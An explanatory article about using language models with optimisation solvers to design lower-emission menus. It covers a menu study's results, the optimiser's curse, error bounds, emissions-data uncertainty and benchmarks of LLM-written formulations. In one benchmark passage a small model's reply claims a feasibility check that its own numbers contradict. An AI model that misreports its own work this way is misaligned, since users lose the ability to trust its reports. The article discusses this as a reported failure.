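Thomas and colleagues recruited 552 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each person saw one of eleven menus, so about 50 people saw each. They chose a dish, knowing they would not receive it, and rated their satisfaction with the set of choices from 1 to 10. They also rated how likely they were to visit the restaurant and to recommend it to friends.

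The table gives the raw averages. Emissions are in kilograms of CO2e per kilogram of food ordered, and the animal figures are also per kilogram.

| Menu | Day | Emissions | Satisfaction | Vegetarian or vegan orders | Animals killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 44.91 | 8.40 | 20% | 0.08 |
| Original, vegetarian dishes listed first | 2 | 37.37 | 8.20 | 28% | 0.13 |
| Original without beef | 1 | 21.65 | 7.74 | 24% | 0.16 |
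| Original, vegetarian dishes only | 1 | 19.87 | 6.82 | 100% | 0.00 |
| o1-preview alone | 2 | 9.64 | 6.51 | 100% | 0.00 |
| o1-preview with solver | 1 | 8.70 | 8.44 | 54% | 0.08 |
| o1-preview with solver, plain ingredient lists | 2 | 11.05 | 7.48 | 36% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with solver | 1 | 10.68 | 7.77 | 58% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with solver | 1 | 11.71 | 7.59 | 31% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o with solver | 1 | 8.53 | 7.38 | 52% | 0.17 |
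| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with solver | 1 | 10.16 | 7.30 | 38% | 0.16 |

On average, the menu that o1-preview wrote alone had slightly higher emissions and much lower satisfaction than the one the solver assembled from its dishes, so it was worse on both of the manager's objectives.

A menu with ten meat and fish dishes can cause lower emissions than a vegetarian one because emissions depend on what people order and vegetarian dishes vary so much in theirs. Orders from the vegetarian half of the original menu caused 19.87 kg of emissions, hardly less than orders from the menu without beef. This is probably because of cheese, which causes more emissions per kilogram than pork or chicken in the data the study used.

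The study's main result is a 79% cut in emissions with satisfaction maintained. That figure comes from a regression that adjusts for the diners' age, gender, race and dietary preferences, in case the two groups differed. The raw averages, 44.91 for the original menu and 8.70 for the best solver-made menu, give a cut of 81%. The raw cut for the menu that o1-preview wrote alone also happens to be 79%. The effect is far too large to be chance, and the results were similar without the vegans and vegetarians in the sample.

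The evidence that satisfaction was maintained is weaker. Adjusted satisfaction fell by 0.04 points, with a p-value of 0.93, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 93% of the time. These figures imply a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 0.9 points. The study therefore rules out a collapse in satisfaction like the one from o1-preview's vegetarian menu, but not a loss of half a point. Diners were also about 5% less likely to recommend the restaurant, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

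### The other four menus

All five solver-made menus cut emissions by 74–81% in the raw averages, so this result doesn't depend on the choice of language model, but the satisfaction result does. The menus from Llama, Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude scored between 7.30 and 7.77 for satisfaction, against 8.40 for the original. The original menu with only the beef removed scored 7.74, higher than three of the four, but its emissions were roughly double theirs.

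The abstract reports only the best menu of the five, and some of its lead over the mean of the five is probably luck. Even if all five menus had been equally good, the highest average from five groups of about 50 people would be expected to exceed that mean by about 0.4 points. The actual lead was 0.74 points. A restaurant that tried the method with a new language model should probably expect satisfaction between 7.3 and 8.4, rather than assume it will match the original.

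For every menu, the solver kept expected animal deaths at or below those for the original menu, but it relied on ratings that did not predict what diners ordered. When people placed their orders, the menus from Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude caused about twice as many deaths per kilogram as the original, and Llama's caused about 50% more. Chance may explain part of this, though all four menus erred in the same direction. A few extra chicken dishes among 50 orders make a visible difference, and just rearranging the original menu's dishes gave 0.13 deaths per kilogram instead of 0.08.

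### Which part of the pipeline earned the result?

The ratings are the least likely explanation. Thomas and colleagues tested them by checking, for pairs of dishes, whether the higher-rated dish also received more orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were right for 73% of pairs, the best result, yet its menu had the lowest satisfaction of the five. The ratings by o1-preview were right for 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and its menu had the highest satisfaction.

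The test is noisy because 50 orders were spread over 36 dishes, so most dishes had only one or two orders. In at least half of the pairs, the dishes differed by a single order. But o1-preview's ratings did no better on the quarter of pairs with the widest gaps. They were right for exactly half of those pairs, while Claude's were right for 85%.

An ablation, which repeats the experiment with one component removed, points to the descriptions instead. The researchers kept the 36 dishes from o1-preview's solver-made menu but replaced its descriptions of the new dishes with lists of ingredients. For example, diners no longer read that the mushroom tagliatelle was "an indulgent pasta dish", only that it contained mushrooms, pasta, mascarpone, spinach, garlic oil and basil. New dishes' share of orders fell from 44% to 20%, satisfaction fell from 8.44 to 7.48, and emissions rose from 8.70 to 11.05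 kg.

The same ratings now predicted orders much better, getting 70% of all pairs right and 84% of those with the widest gaps. Since o1-preview had rated the dishes by name alone, its ratings may have been a fair guide to how the plain dishes would sell, and its own descriptions may then have changed what people ordered. In The Bittman Project's *Are Better Menus a Key to Fighting Climate Change?* (2025), Kristina Gligorić, one of the researchers, also credits the wording. She says that "what makes it possible" is that language models also edit names and descriptions, for example turning "salted tofu" into "veggie Asian bowl".

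The table shows roughly where the improvements came from. Emissions from the average order fell by 36 kg of CO2e per kilogram of food between the original menu and the best one. Removing beef, which takes no AI or solver, accounts for 23 kg of that. The solver's selection, with plain ingredient lists for the new dishes, accounts for about 11 kg more, and the descriptions for the last 2 kg. Satisfaction fell from 8.40 to 7.74 without beef and to 7.48 with the solver's selection, and returned to 8.44 only when the descriptions were added. The choice of dishes therefore produced most of the emissions cut, but satisfaction seems to have held up largely because of how the menu described them.

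This finding has limits. Ingredient lists replaced only the new dishes' descriptions, so half of the menu listed plain ingredients while the original dishes were still "succulent" or "slow-roasted". Any competent description, including one by a restaurant's own staff, might have closed the gap. The descriptions also can't explain the differences between language models. Llama gave three of its salads the same sentence, "a flavorful and refreshing salad perfect for any time of the year", yet its menu had the second-highest satisfaction of the five.

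Appealing descriptions alone were not enough to satisfy people either. When o1-preview revised the whole menu alone, it wrote new descriptions for all 36 dishes, and satisfaction was 6.51. Those descriptions were shorter, but the more obvious difference is that the menu had no meat. More than half of the diners given the solver-made menu ordered a vegetarian or vegan dish even though meat was available. But the survey asked about the set of choices, so people may have valued having the pork ribs on the menu without ordering them.

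The solver made a real contribution by keeping those meat dishes within an emissions limit, but it is less clear that the job needed a solver. A cook could have taken the original menu, crossed out the beef and lamb, and filled the gaps with the language model's most promising dishes. None of the eleven menus tested such a rule, so the study doesn't show how much exact optimisation would improve on it. The menus without beef and without meat are imperfect substitutes for that test because they had only 31 and 17 dishes, and people may be less satisfied with a shorter list.

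The position of the new dishes explains little of the fall in emissions. The solver-made menus listed them first, which might have drawn attention to them, but listing the vegetarian dishes first on the original menu cut emissions by only 17%. Adding plant-based options may not be enough either. In an online trial with a menu modelled on Chipotle's, Green, Hope and colleagues (2025), in *Research report*, found that one or two extra plant-based fillings did not change what people chose. By contrast, the solver-made menus added 15 to 18 dishes and removed the beef. Maya Mathur worked on both the trial and the study of solver-made menus.

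Several of these comparisons are weaker because they are between menus tested on different days with different people. The researchers tested eight menus on the first day and three on the next, and assigned menus at random only within each day. They tested the original menu and all five solver-made menus with full descriptions on the first day, and o1-preview's vegetarian menu and the menu with ingredient lists on the second. The original dishes scored 8.40 on the first day and 8.20 on the second, so the second group does not seem to have been much harder to please.

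### From orders to meals

Participants in this study didn't eat the meals, so they had no reason to choose as they would with their own money and appetite, and they rated dishes they hadn't tasted. This matters more for a menu that succeeded partly because of its descriptions, since giving "salted tofu" a better name doesn't change how it tastes. The language models also did poorly at predicting actual taste. In a separate test, Thomas and colleagues asked them which of two plant-based meat products a panel of tasters had rated higher, and no model beat a random baseline on overall satisfaction.

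The emissions figures are approximate because they depend only on a dish's main ingredient. A three-cheese omelette, for example, counts as eggs, and the cheddar, mozzarella and grana add nothing. The prompts included this rule, and there is no sign that the language models exploited it, but some of the new dishes would have higher emissions than the study implies. The calculation also leaves out portion sizes and food waste.

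Thomas and colleagues acknowledge these limits and note that a human chef with the same menu and constraints would have been a stronger baseline. A chef would probably have seen that some pork and chicken should stay. The study shows that a language model with a solver did better than a language model alone, but not whether it would do better than a chef. The Bittman Project went well beyond the evidence when it assured readers that menus improved in this way would be "just as satisfying as the old ones".

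As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the study, a restaurant trial of its menus, or a repeat with newer language models. A repeat would take little work, since the lay summary of *What can large language models do for sustainable food?* links to the code. Today's language models are much stronger than o1-preview and can write and run optimisation code themselves, so the 2024 result is poor evidence that a current model would still remove all the meat. *Compliance of large language model generated meal plans with polish dietary recommendations* does cover newer systems, including GPT-5.5, but it compares their menus with nutritional guidelines.

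Real diners have eaten from menus that a computer optimised without a language model, as in the Bristol trial by Flynn and colleagues. The nearest test of food designed by generative AI is on burgers. In *Generative AI enables human-centered design of sustainable plant-based foods*, Tac and Kuhl (2026) used a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, to generate recipes for six plant-based burgers. An executive chef adjusted the quantities. In a San Francisco restaurant, 101 people who were neither vegetarian nor vegan tasted all six without knowing what was in them.

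The mushroom burger scored 5.3 out of 7 for overall liking, the same as a Big Mac, with less than a third of the estimated environmental impact. Most of the other burgers had about a tenth of the Big Mac's impact, but people liked them less. The chickpea burger scored 4.6, the lentil burger 4.3 and a savoury oat burger 3.1. The tasters had no names or descriptions, so these scores reflect the food itself, including the chef's corrections. The Big Mac's score came from an earlier survey at the same restaurant, and Tac and Kuhl note that a blind comparison by the same tasters would be a stronger test.

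## What does an optimum prove when the satisfaction scores are estimates?

The solver in the Stanford study chose its menus using ratings that a language model had estimated from the names of the dishes. A solver can prove that a menu is optimal for such ratings even if they badly mismatch what people like. How useful the proof is to a restaurant depends on how large the errors in the ratings are and which dishes they affect.

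In the canteen, one beef and nine chicken lunches earn 72 points, and the certificate proves that no plan under the 26 kg cap can earn more. If diners actually value a chicken lunch at 6 points instead of 7, and the scores for beef and lentils are right, the certified plan earns 9 + 9 × 6 = 63 points. The sample plan, which was 4 points below the optimum under the estimated scores, earns 18 + 12 + 36 = 66.

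No plan can beat 66. Chicken and lentils are now worth the same, so ten lunches earn 60 points plus 3 for each beef lunch, and the cap leaves room for only two of those. An error of one point on one dish has made the rejected plan optimal and the certified plan 3 points worse than it. (The sample plan is still dominated, because two beef and eight lentil lunches earn the same 66 points with 24 kg.)

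### How much can wrong scores cost?

If we know how far off the scores could be, we can limit the damage. Write $S(x)$ for the points a plan really earns and $\hat S(x)$ for its estimated points. If a plan has $K$ items and each score is wrong by at most $e$, the plan's total is wrong by at most $Ke$. Let $\hat x$ be the plan the solver chooses and $x^*$ the plan that is really best. Then

$$S(\hat x) \;\ge\; \hat S(\hat x) - Ke \;\ge\; \hat S(x^*) - Ke \;\ge\; S(x^*) - 2Ke$$

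The outer steps allow for the errors on the two plans. The middle step holds because the solver's plan has an estimated score at least as high as the other plan's. So the solver's plan loses at most $2Ke$ points, or $2e$ per item.

With ten lunches and scores that are off by up to one point, the bound is 20 points, while the actual loss in the example was 3. The bound is so cautious because it assumes that every lunch in the solver's plan is overrated and every lunch in the best plan is underrated. That can't happen to a dish that appears in both. We can tighten the bound for any rival plan by counting only the $m$ lunches that differ and subtracting the solver's lead on the estimated scores:

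$$\text{loss} \;\le\; 2me - \text{estimated lead}$$

In the canteen, the plan that could beat the certified one by the most is two beef and eight lentil lunches. It differs from the certified plan in nine lunches and has an estimated total 6 points lower. Errors of one point per score could shift that difference by up to 2 points for each of these lunches, so this plan could beat the certified one by at most 18 − 6 = 12 points. It would do so if the true scores were 10 for beef, 6 for chicken and 7 for lentils. A manager who trusts each score to within a point therefore knows that no plan under the cap beats the certified one by more than 12 points with the actual diners.

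The same rule gives the accuracy needed to reject a plan. The sample plan differs from the certified plan in seven lunches and scores 4 points lower, so rejecting it is safe as long as every score is within 4/14 points (about 0.29) of its true value, a precision that few surveys of diners reach.

Thomas and colleagues prove a similar bound for menus whose objective also rewards variety. In their Proposition 6.1, ratings run from 0 to 1, the variety score $d(x)$ lies between 0 and $D$ and has weight $\lambda$, and each rating is wrong by at most $\epsilon$. The solver's menu then loses at most

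$$2K\epsilon + 2\lambda D$$

This is correct but looser than necessary. The proof allows for an error of up to $\lambda D$ in the variety term, but that term doesn't depend on the ratings, so it is the same in the true and estimated objectives. It cancels when we subtract one objective from the other, which leaves $2K\epsilon$.

The difference matters at the study's settings of 36 dishes rated from 1 to 10 and a weight of 100 on variety. If every rating is within a point of the true score, the first term is 72, while the total of the ratings has a range of 324. The unnecessary term adds 200 for each unit of $D$.

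Neither version covers cases where the estimated scores also determine whether a plan meets the limit. The middle step of the argument requires the truly best plan to be among those the solver could choose, but wrong scores can exclude that plan or admit one that breaks the limit. In the earlier example of a restaurant that had dropped beef, scores of 7 for chicken and 6 for lentils gave a forecast of about 1.54 kg per order, which would meet a limit of 1.6 kg. If diners really rate lentils at 4, they order more chicken and the average is 18/11, or about 1.64 kg, which exceeds the limit.

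The emissions limit in the Stanford study was of this type. The menu made with Gemini 1.5 Pro came to 11.7 kg of CO2e per kilogram of food ordered, slightly more than a quarter of the original menu's measured emissions, which is 11.2 kg. With about 50 orders per menu, chance could easily explain a miss that small, but the solver's guarantee applied only to the predicted orders.

### The optimiser's curse

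Even if the scores are right on average, the best-scoring plan will tend to satisfy people less than estimated. Suppose two dishes are both worth exactly 7 points, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 6 or 8. A planner who picks the dish with the higher estimate sees an 8 in three cases out of four, so the winning estimate averages 7.5, but the diners still get a dish worth 7. With ten such dishes, the winning estimate is almost always 8.

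*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name. It shows that a decision-maker who takes value estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased, because this choice favours options whose values happen to be overestimated.

One of Smith and Winkler's examples has three options with evenly spaced true values and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. Most of the published disappointment figures were too low because of a simulation error, which they later corrected (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The table gives the corrected figures.

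| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, which is also when the choice matters least. A manager who only needs a good menu loses nothing by picking any of three equally good ones, but a manager who has told the school governors to expect 72 points will probably deliver a lower score.

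The curse weakens when a planner selects many items. If all 56 candidate dishes in the Stanford study had been equally appealing, and their ratings had random errors with a standard deviation of one point, the 36 highest-rated dishes would have been overrated by about 0.6 of a point on average. The single highest-rated dish would have been overrated by more than 2 points. The canteen is closer to the single-dish case, because its solver fills nine of ten slots with one dish.

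The usual correction pulls each estimate towards the average for similar items, and pulls harder when the estimate is less reliable. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis does this systematically. *The optimizer's curse (2026)*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, notes that Smith and Winkler use this method, as does a similar article from a year later.

If every score is equally unreliable, the correction changes the predicted total but not the menu. Each score moves the same fraction of the way to the same average, so with a fixed number of lunches the plans keep their order. The menu can change when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose the canteen's dishes average 5 points over the years, hundreds of ratings support the scores for beef and lentils, and chicken's 7 comes from a handful of diners. Moving chicken halfway to the average gives it 6 points, and at that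 score the sample plan ties for best.

### How well do language models predict what people like?

Some language models do better than chance at predicting which of two similar recipes people will rate higher. Thomas and colleagues tested six models on 500 pairs of recipes from Food.com. The recipes in each pair had similar ingredients but significantly different user ratings. GPT-4o picked the better-rated recipe 64% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 63% and o1-preview 60%. The other three did no better than guessing. For the quarter of pairs with the widest gaps in ratings, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 85%. Results were similar on 58 pairs of paywalled recipes posted after the models' release, so memorised reviews probably don't explain the models' accuracy.

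Accuracy was lowest when both recipes were vegetarian. When only one contained meat, the language models chose it more often than users' ratings justified. In a menu problem, an error like that distorts the manager's trade-off between satisfaction and emissions. If the correct score for the canteen's lentils is 7 points instead of 6, ten lentil lunches match ten chicken lunches at 70 points with half the emissions, but a solver using the score of 6 cannot detect this.

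Predicting taste from a list of ingredients was harder still. In the test on plant-based meat products, a simple rule that favoured the product with more fat and salt picked the one tasters preferred in 73% of 85 pairs, compared with 64% for the best language model, o1-preview. Newer language models may do better.

*Leveraging LLMs for predictive insights in food policy and behavioral interventions* reports that a fine-tuned language model predicted the direction of the outcome in about 80% of studies of dietary interventions. Such predictions might help a canteen decide whether to try a change, but they are less useful for scoring dishes, because the solver needs the size of an effect as well as its direction.

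The tests on pairs of recipes have the same limitation. Scores of 9, 7 and 6 for beef, chicken and lentils rank the dishes in the same order as scores of 9, 6.1 and 6, so both sets would do equally well in a test of rankings. But the certified plan is best by 4 points under the first set, while the sample plan is ahead by 2.3 under the second. An accuracy rate for pairs therefore can't be used to find the $e$ in the bound. To estimate $e$, a canteen could collect real ratings for a few dozen of its dishes and compare them with the language model's scores. The largest misses matter most, since the bound depends on the worst error.

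### Emissions figures are estimates too

Under a cap, errors in emissions data have more abrupt effects than errors in scores. The certified plan uses all 26 kg, so even a slight underestimate of its total emissions means it exceeds the limit. If errors are as likely to be high as low, a plan exactly at its cap has about an even chance of breaking it. The optimiser's curse raises that chance, because the solver favours dishes whose emissions are underestimated.

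The errors can be large because emissions vary so much between farms. *Reducing food's environmental impacts through producers and consumers* (Poore and Nemecek, 2018) combined data from about 38,700 farms in 119 countries. Beef from herds kept only for meat averages 50 kg of CO2e per 100 g of protein, but the lowest-emitting tenth of production is below 20 kg and the highest-emitting tenth is above 105 kg. Chicken averages 5.7 kg, with the lowest tenth below 2.4 kg and the highest above about 12 kg.

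If the canteen's figures of 8 kg for a beef lunch and 2 kg for a chicken lunch are averages, the same proportions imply that its one beef lunch could cause anything from about 3 to 17 kg of emissions. The nine chicken lunches could cause about 8 to 38 kg if all the chicken comes from the same supplier, so the chicken adds more uncertainty than the beef. Buying from several suppliers would narrow the range, because high and low figures would partly cancel.

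Rankings are much more reliable. Using the same data, Our World in Data's *Less meat is nearly always better than sustainable meat* (2020) compares the highest-emission pea producers, which cause 0.8 kg per 100 g of protein, with the lowest-emission beef producers, which cause 9 kg. The worst chicken and the best beef overlap somewhat. A canteen can still be confident that replacing beef with lentils cuts emissions, even when it can't tell whether a particular menu is under 26 kg.

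Planners usually reduce such a spread to a single number, and the choice matters. *Reduced meat and dairy consumption improves health, environmental and most nutritional outcomes*, a study of Scottish diets, used a database of about 70,000 supermarket items. Each item has a distribution of possible impacts, depending on where and how its ingredients were produced, and the researchers used the median. For beef as a whole, Our World in Data puts the median at 25 kg and the mean at 35 kg, because a minority of producers have very high emissions. A buyer supplied by many farms will end up near the mean, so checking a cap with medians would understate beef emissions by more than a quarter.

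Databases also give different figures for the same food. Aslan, Heijungs and Ilievski (2025), in *The Carbon Footprint Wizard*, built a chatbot that looks up ingredients in three public databases. Its estimate for one vegetarian pizza ranged from 0.14 to 0.84 kg, a sixfold difference, partly because the databases count different stages of a food's life cycle. The chatbot also left out the oven's emissions. Aslan and colleagues did not measure its accuracy because nobody has true values for whole meals to compare with. A World Wildlife Fund analysis, reported in Trellis' *Why carbon accounting for food products needs an overhaul*, found that the emissions attributed to a single food product can vary tenfold to a hundredfold.

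A language model can fill gaps in a database, but the tests so far mostly cover goods other than food. Spillo, De Filippo and colleagues (2026), in *Eco-Amazon*, asked o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to estimate the footprints of 159 electronic, household and clothing products whose makers publish official figures. The estimate for a wireless mouse was 4.00 kg, against an official figure of 3.97 kg. For a computer monitor with an official footprint of 541 kg, both models estimated less than 240 kg.

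On the usual scale, where 0 means no relationship, the correlations for the rankings range from 0.51 for clothing to 0.93. Spillo and colleagues, who consider the rankings remarkably robust, report 0.76 to 0.96 because they rescaled the correlations to run from 0 to 1. Average errors were largest for high-emission products, reaching 285 kg for household goods. This is partly expected, since the same percentage error is more kilograms when emissions are higher, but the error in kilograms is what matters under a cap on total emissions.

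Newer language models do better, but not well enough to certify a menu. *PCFBench (2026)* tested eight models from four companies, and the best came within a factor of two of the declared footprint for 77% of products. When the models had to build the estimate step by step, from components and their emissions, the figure fell to 37–58%. In many cases the components did not add up to the product's weight. Trellis' *Why AI carbon footprinting tools are prone to misleading results* reports that the products came from materials, chemicals, textiles and other sectors, and that the researchers work for Watershed, which sells its own footprinting tool. Estimating a lasagne's footprint from its recipe is also a step-by-step process, so the lower figures may be the better guide for menus.

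Asking the same question several times reduces only the part of the error that varies between answers. Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026), in *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*, treat repeated answers as a sample and combine them with consistency checks and web searches. On 30 ingredients, taking the median of repeated answers alone left a median error of 31.9% in nutrient ratios, and the full method cut this to 10.1%.

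### What the remedies cost

Sensitivity analysis is the cheapest remedy. The planner changes one number at a time and finds the point at which the best plan changes. For the canteen's certified plan under the 26 kg cap, the results are:

| Dish | Estimated score | Scores for which the plan stays optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Beef | 9 | 7 to 13 |
| Chicken | 7 | 6.43 to 9 |
| Lentils | 6 | up to 6.67 |

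The plan can stay optimal with an error of 2 points in the score for beef, but only about half a point in the score for chicken. The analysis takes a few extra solver runs, or none for a linear program, where the solver can calculate the ranges from its final solution. However, it changes only one score at a time, so it can miss the effect of errors in several scores. If chicken is worth 6.7 and lentils 6.4, each score is within its own range, yet the sample plan totals 69.8 points and the certified plan 69.3.

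The manager can also use the table to decide which dishes are worth a survey. If diners' ratings of a dish have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 50 ratings has a margin of error of about 0.55 points, just small enough to distinguish a true score of 7 from the tipping point at 6.43. Four ratings would be enough for beef. The equivalent for emissions is to ask suppliers for data from their own farms. Poore and Nemecek found that easily measured substitutes such as crop yield explain little of the difference between farms, at most 27% in 47 of the 48 combinations they assessed. Many suppliers won't have the data, and collecting it costs far more than a questionnaire in the canteen.

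Robust optimisation builds the remaining uncertainty into the formulation. The planner gives a range for each uncertain number, and the solver finds the plan that does best in the worst case those ranges allow. For a cap, this amounts to a safety margin. If the true emissions of every dish in the canteen might be up to 25% above the stated figure, the plan must stay within 26/1.25 = 20.8 kg on the stated figures. The best choice is then ten chicken lunches, with 70 points, 2 fewer than the certified plan. If the true emissions could be double the stated figures, the cap falls to 13 kg and the best plan is three chicken and seven lentil lunches, with 63 points, 9 fewer than the certified plan.

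The method works less well for satisfaction scores. If every score might be one point too high, every ten-lunch plan loses 10 points in the worst case and the solver's choice doesn't change. If only chicken is uncertain, with a true score between 6 and 8, the solver assumes 6 and chooses a plan with two beef lunches, such as the sample plan. That guarantees 66 points, against 63 for the certified plan. But the sample plan scores 4 points less than the certified plan if chicken is worth 7, as estimated, and 11 points less if it is worth 8.

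Giving up 4 to 11 points to avoid losing 3 is not worthwhile. A planner can instead use minimax regret, which means having the solver minimise the largest possible loss compared with the best plan in hindsight. By that standard the certified plan is the best choice, since it never loses more than 3 points. Minimax regret takes more computation, because the solver has to compare each plan with the best alternative for every possible set of scores.

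A trial of the finished menu is the most expensive check, and the only one here that doesn't depend on adding up scores for separate dishes. It can show that people tire of chicken by the ninth lunch, or that two dishes compete for the same diners. It also avoids the optimiser's curse if the diners' answers weren't used to choose the menu. A canteen that tries five menus and keeps the favourite reintroduces the curse, and needs a new group of diners to measure how good that menu is.

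The main expense is measuring satisfaction precisely. With about 50 people per menu, the Stanford study had a margin of error of roughly 0.9 of a point on satisfaction. Halving that would take about 200 people per menu, and they would have to eat the food for their scores to be good evidence of how satisfying the lunches are.

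## Can a language model state the problem correctly for the solver?

In the early 1950s, George Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and Dantzig decided to let a computer choose his meals. He worked at the RAND Corporation in California, which had an IBM 701. He gave it data on more than 500 foods and limited himself to under 1,500 calories a day. Because diets leave people hungry, he asked for the foods that would make him feel fullest. He measured fullness as the weight of a food minus the weight of the water in it.

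Dantzig's wife Anne thought the first diet "a bit weird but conceivable", until he told her it included 500 gallons of vinegar. The data source listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so every gallon counted as filling. Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food and ran the program again. The next diet called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit out the brine. The nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, and his doctor said they didn't need one because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig limited himself to three cubes, and the next diet included two pounds of bran. When he limited bran too, the program's answer included two pounds of blackstrap molasses. Anne then put him on a diet of her own, based partly on the computer's, and he lost 22 pounds.

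Each time, the solver had correctly solved the problem it was given. The vinegar came from an error in the data and the bouillon cubes from a missing limit, and both mattered because the objective rewarded dry weight. Dantzig wrote his formulation himself, but a language model that writes one from a manager's request can make the same kinds of mistake. The solver will then optimise the plan for that faulty formulation.

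### Four kinds of error

With ten lunches and a 26 kg cap, the correct formulation of the canteen problem gives one beef lunch and nine chicken lunches, for a total of 72 points. The table shows what a solver returns when the formulation contains a single mistake.

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint | Nothing fixes the number of lunches at ten | 26 lentil lunches |
| Wrong variable type | Each dish is served once or not at all | No feasible plan |
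| Wrong objective | Minimise emissions instead of maximising points | Ten lentil lunches |
| Miscopied data | A chicken lunch causes 3 kg instead of 2 kg | Eight chicken and two lentil lunches |

A manager would notice the first two errors at once. The last is harder to spot because eight chicken lunches and two lentil lunches look like a sensible compromise, but they earn only 68 points, 4 fewer than the canteen could have earned.

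*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a wrong variable type. The task was to choose among five foods to get at least 100 g of protein, 180 g of carbohydrate and 1,796 kilocalories at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B-Base, a small language model, treated each food as a yes-or-no choice. One unit of each food provides a total of only 50 g of protein and 836 kilocalories, so no plan was feasible and the program stopped with an error. The model's reply included a feasibility check, which claimed that two of the foods would meet the requirements, although together they contain only 22 g of protein.

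The request itself was fine, so a shopper who responded by relaxing the protein target would have been fixing the wrong thing.

After further training, the same language model allowed any whole number of units and found the correct minimum of $32. The training method, OPT-Zero, uses no human-written examples. One language model alternates between inventing optimisation problems and solving them from their descriptions alone, while Gurobi supplies the correct answers. Training raised accuracy on 1,492 test problems from 68.4% to 90.3%, higher than that of much larger general-purpose language models such as GLM-5, at 85.9%. Results on realistic problems were weaker. The trained model solved 54.8% of 42 industrial problems, and a larger language model trained the same way solved only 11.7% of 213 problems of industrial size.

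The $32 solution to the diet problem is 16 units of a single food. It correctly answers the request, which didn't mention variety, but it has the same fault as Dantzig's two pounds of bran.

If the formulation had allowed fractions of a unit, the answer would have been 15.75 units for $31.51. Jiang and colleagues count an answer as correct in their main tests if its value is within 5% of the reference, so this answer would have passed despite the wrong variable type.

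### Why a matching optimum proves little

Even an exact match can hide a mistake. In *Peering Inside the Black Box*, Refai and Ahmed (2025) compared generated formulations with correct ones piece by piece. They gave GPT-5 and two small open language models, LLaMA 3.1 and DeepSeek Math, four standard problems with six styles of prompt. One problem was to find the cheapest diet that meets nutritional requirements. For each reply, they measured the share of the correct constraints it contained and the gap between its optimal value and the true one.

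On the diet problem, GPT-5 included every constraint under five of the six prompts, but only 40% of them under the one that asked for program-like reasoning. DeepSeek Math missed a fifth of the constraints under four prompts, and LLaMA did so under one, mainly by omitting the rule that no food can have a negative quantity. All 18 optimality gaps on this problem were still 0.00.

Without the rule against negative quantities, a plan could include 16 chicken lunches and minus 6 lentil lunches. On paper that is ten lunches with 26 kg of emissions and 76 points, and bigger swaps would raise the score without limit.

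Omitting the rule that quantities can't be negative may not have affected the answer to Refai and Ahmed's diet problem, because the rule makes no difference if the cheapest diet contains some of every food. Gurobi, the solver that calculated the optimal values, also applies this rule by default, so it may have restored it. One of DeepSeek Math's formulations scored zero for identifying the variables but still reached the right optimum, so it must have been corrected somewhere, most likely when the mathematics was converted into solver code.

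Their aircraft landing problem is a clearer case. Three aircraft must land as close as possible to their target times while staying a safe interval apart. Under four of the six prompts, GPT-5 stated the separation rules only in part, and the gap was again 0.00. In the test data the target times are 4, 8 and 14, and no pair of aircraft needs an interval of more than 4. All three can land exactly on time, so the separation rules have no effect on the answer. If two aircraft were due at the same time, a formulation without the full rules might let them land too close together.

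The same thing can happen in the canteen. Suppose the manager also asks for at most one beef lunch, and the language model leaves this rule out. The best plan under the 26 kg cap has only one beef lunch anyway, so the faulty formulation still gives the right plan, with 72 points. If the cap rises to 32 kg, the faulty formulation gives two beef and eight chicken lunches, with 74 points, while the best plan that obeys the rule still has 72. A miscopied number can also go unnoticed. The best plan contains no lentils, so entering a lentil score of 5 instead of 6 doesn't change the optimum.

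An error like this is more serious when the canteen uses the formulation to check plans, because a checker must be right about any proposed plan, and a matching optimum tests the formulation only on its best plan. Without the beef rule, the formulation still finds the best plan under 26 kg, but a checker using it would pass the sample plan, which has two beef lunches, as feasible.

### Copying the numbers

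For large problems, putting the numbers in the right places can be harder than choosing the right constraints. *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested both skills with Text2Opt-Bench, a collection of Gurobi-solved problems in 12 categories. The language models had to write Gurobi code, and an answer counted as correct if its optimal value was within 0.01% of the known one.

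On the smaller problems in 11 of the categories, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were right 86–88% of the time. In the category closest to the canteen manager's request, which involves planning shipments to keep both cost and emissions down, scores ranged from 70% for GPT-5 to 98% for Sonnet 4.6.

Gao and colleagues then enlarged the data in three categories without changing the structure of the problems. Average accuracy fell from 83% to 68% for GPT-5 and from 72% to 11% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. In one category, transporting goods from suppliers to customers, both models had solved all 50 small problems, so they could formulate these problems correctly, but GPT-5-Nano solved only 32% of the large ones.

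Very few copying errors are enough to cause this. If a language model copies each number independently with 99.9% accuracy, it will copy a table of 1,000 numbers without a mistake only 37% of the time. A canteen with 20 figures for each of 50 dishes has a table of that size.

One of GPT-5's incorrect formulations had 12 variables and 13 constraints, and its only error was an extra number. The figure 3.16 belonged in a constraint on safety risk, but GPT-5 also put it in a constraint on late deliveries. This changed the optimal value from 581.41 to 580.06, or about 0.2%, too little to notice by looking at the plan. In the same category of problems, 87% of GPT-5's errors of this kind changed the optimal value by less than 5%, so they would have passed the test used for OPT-Zero.

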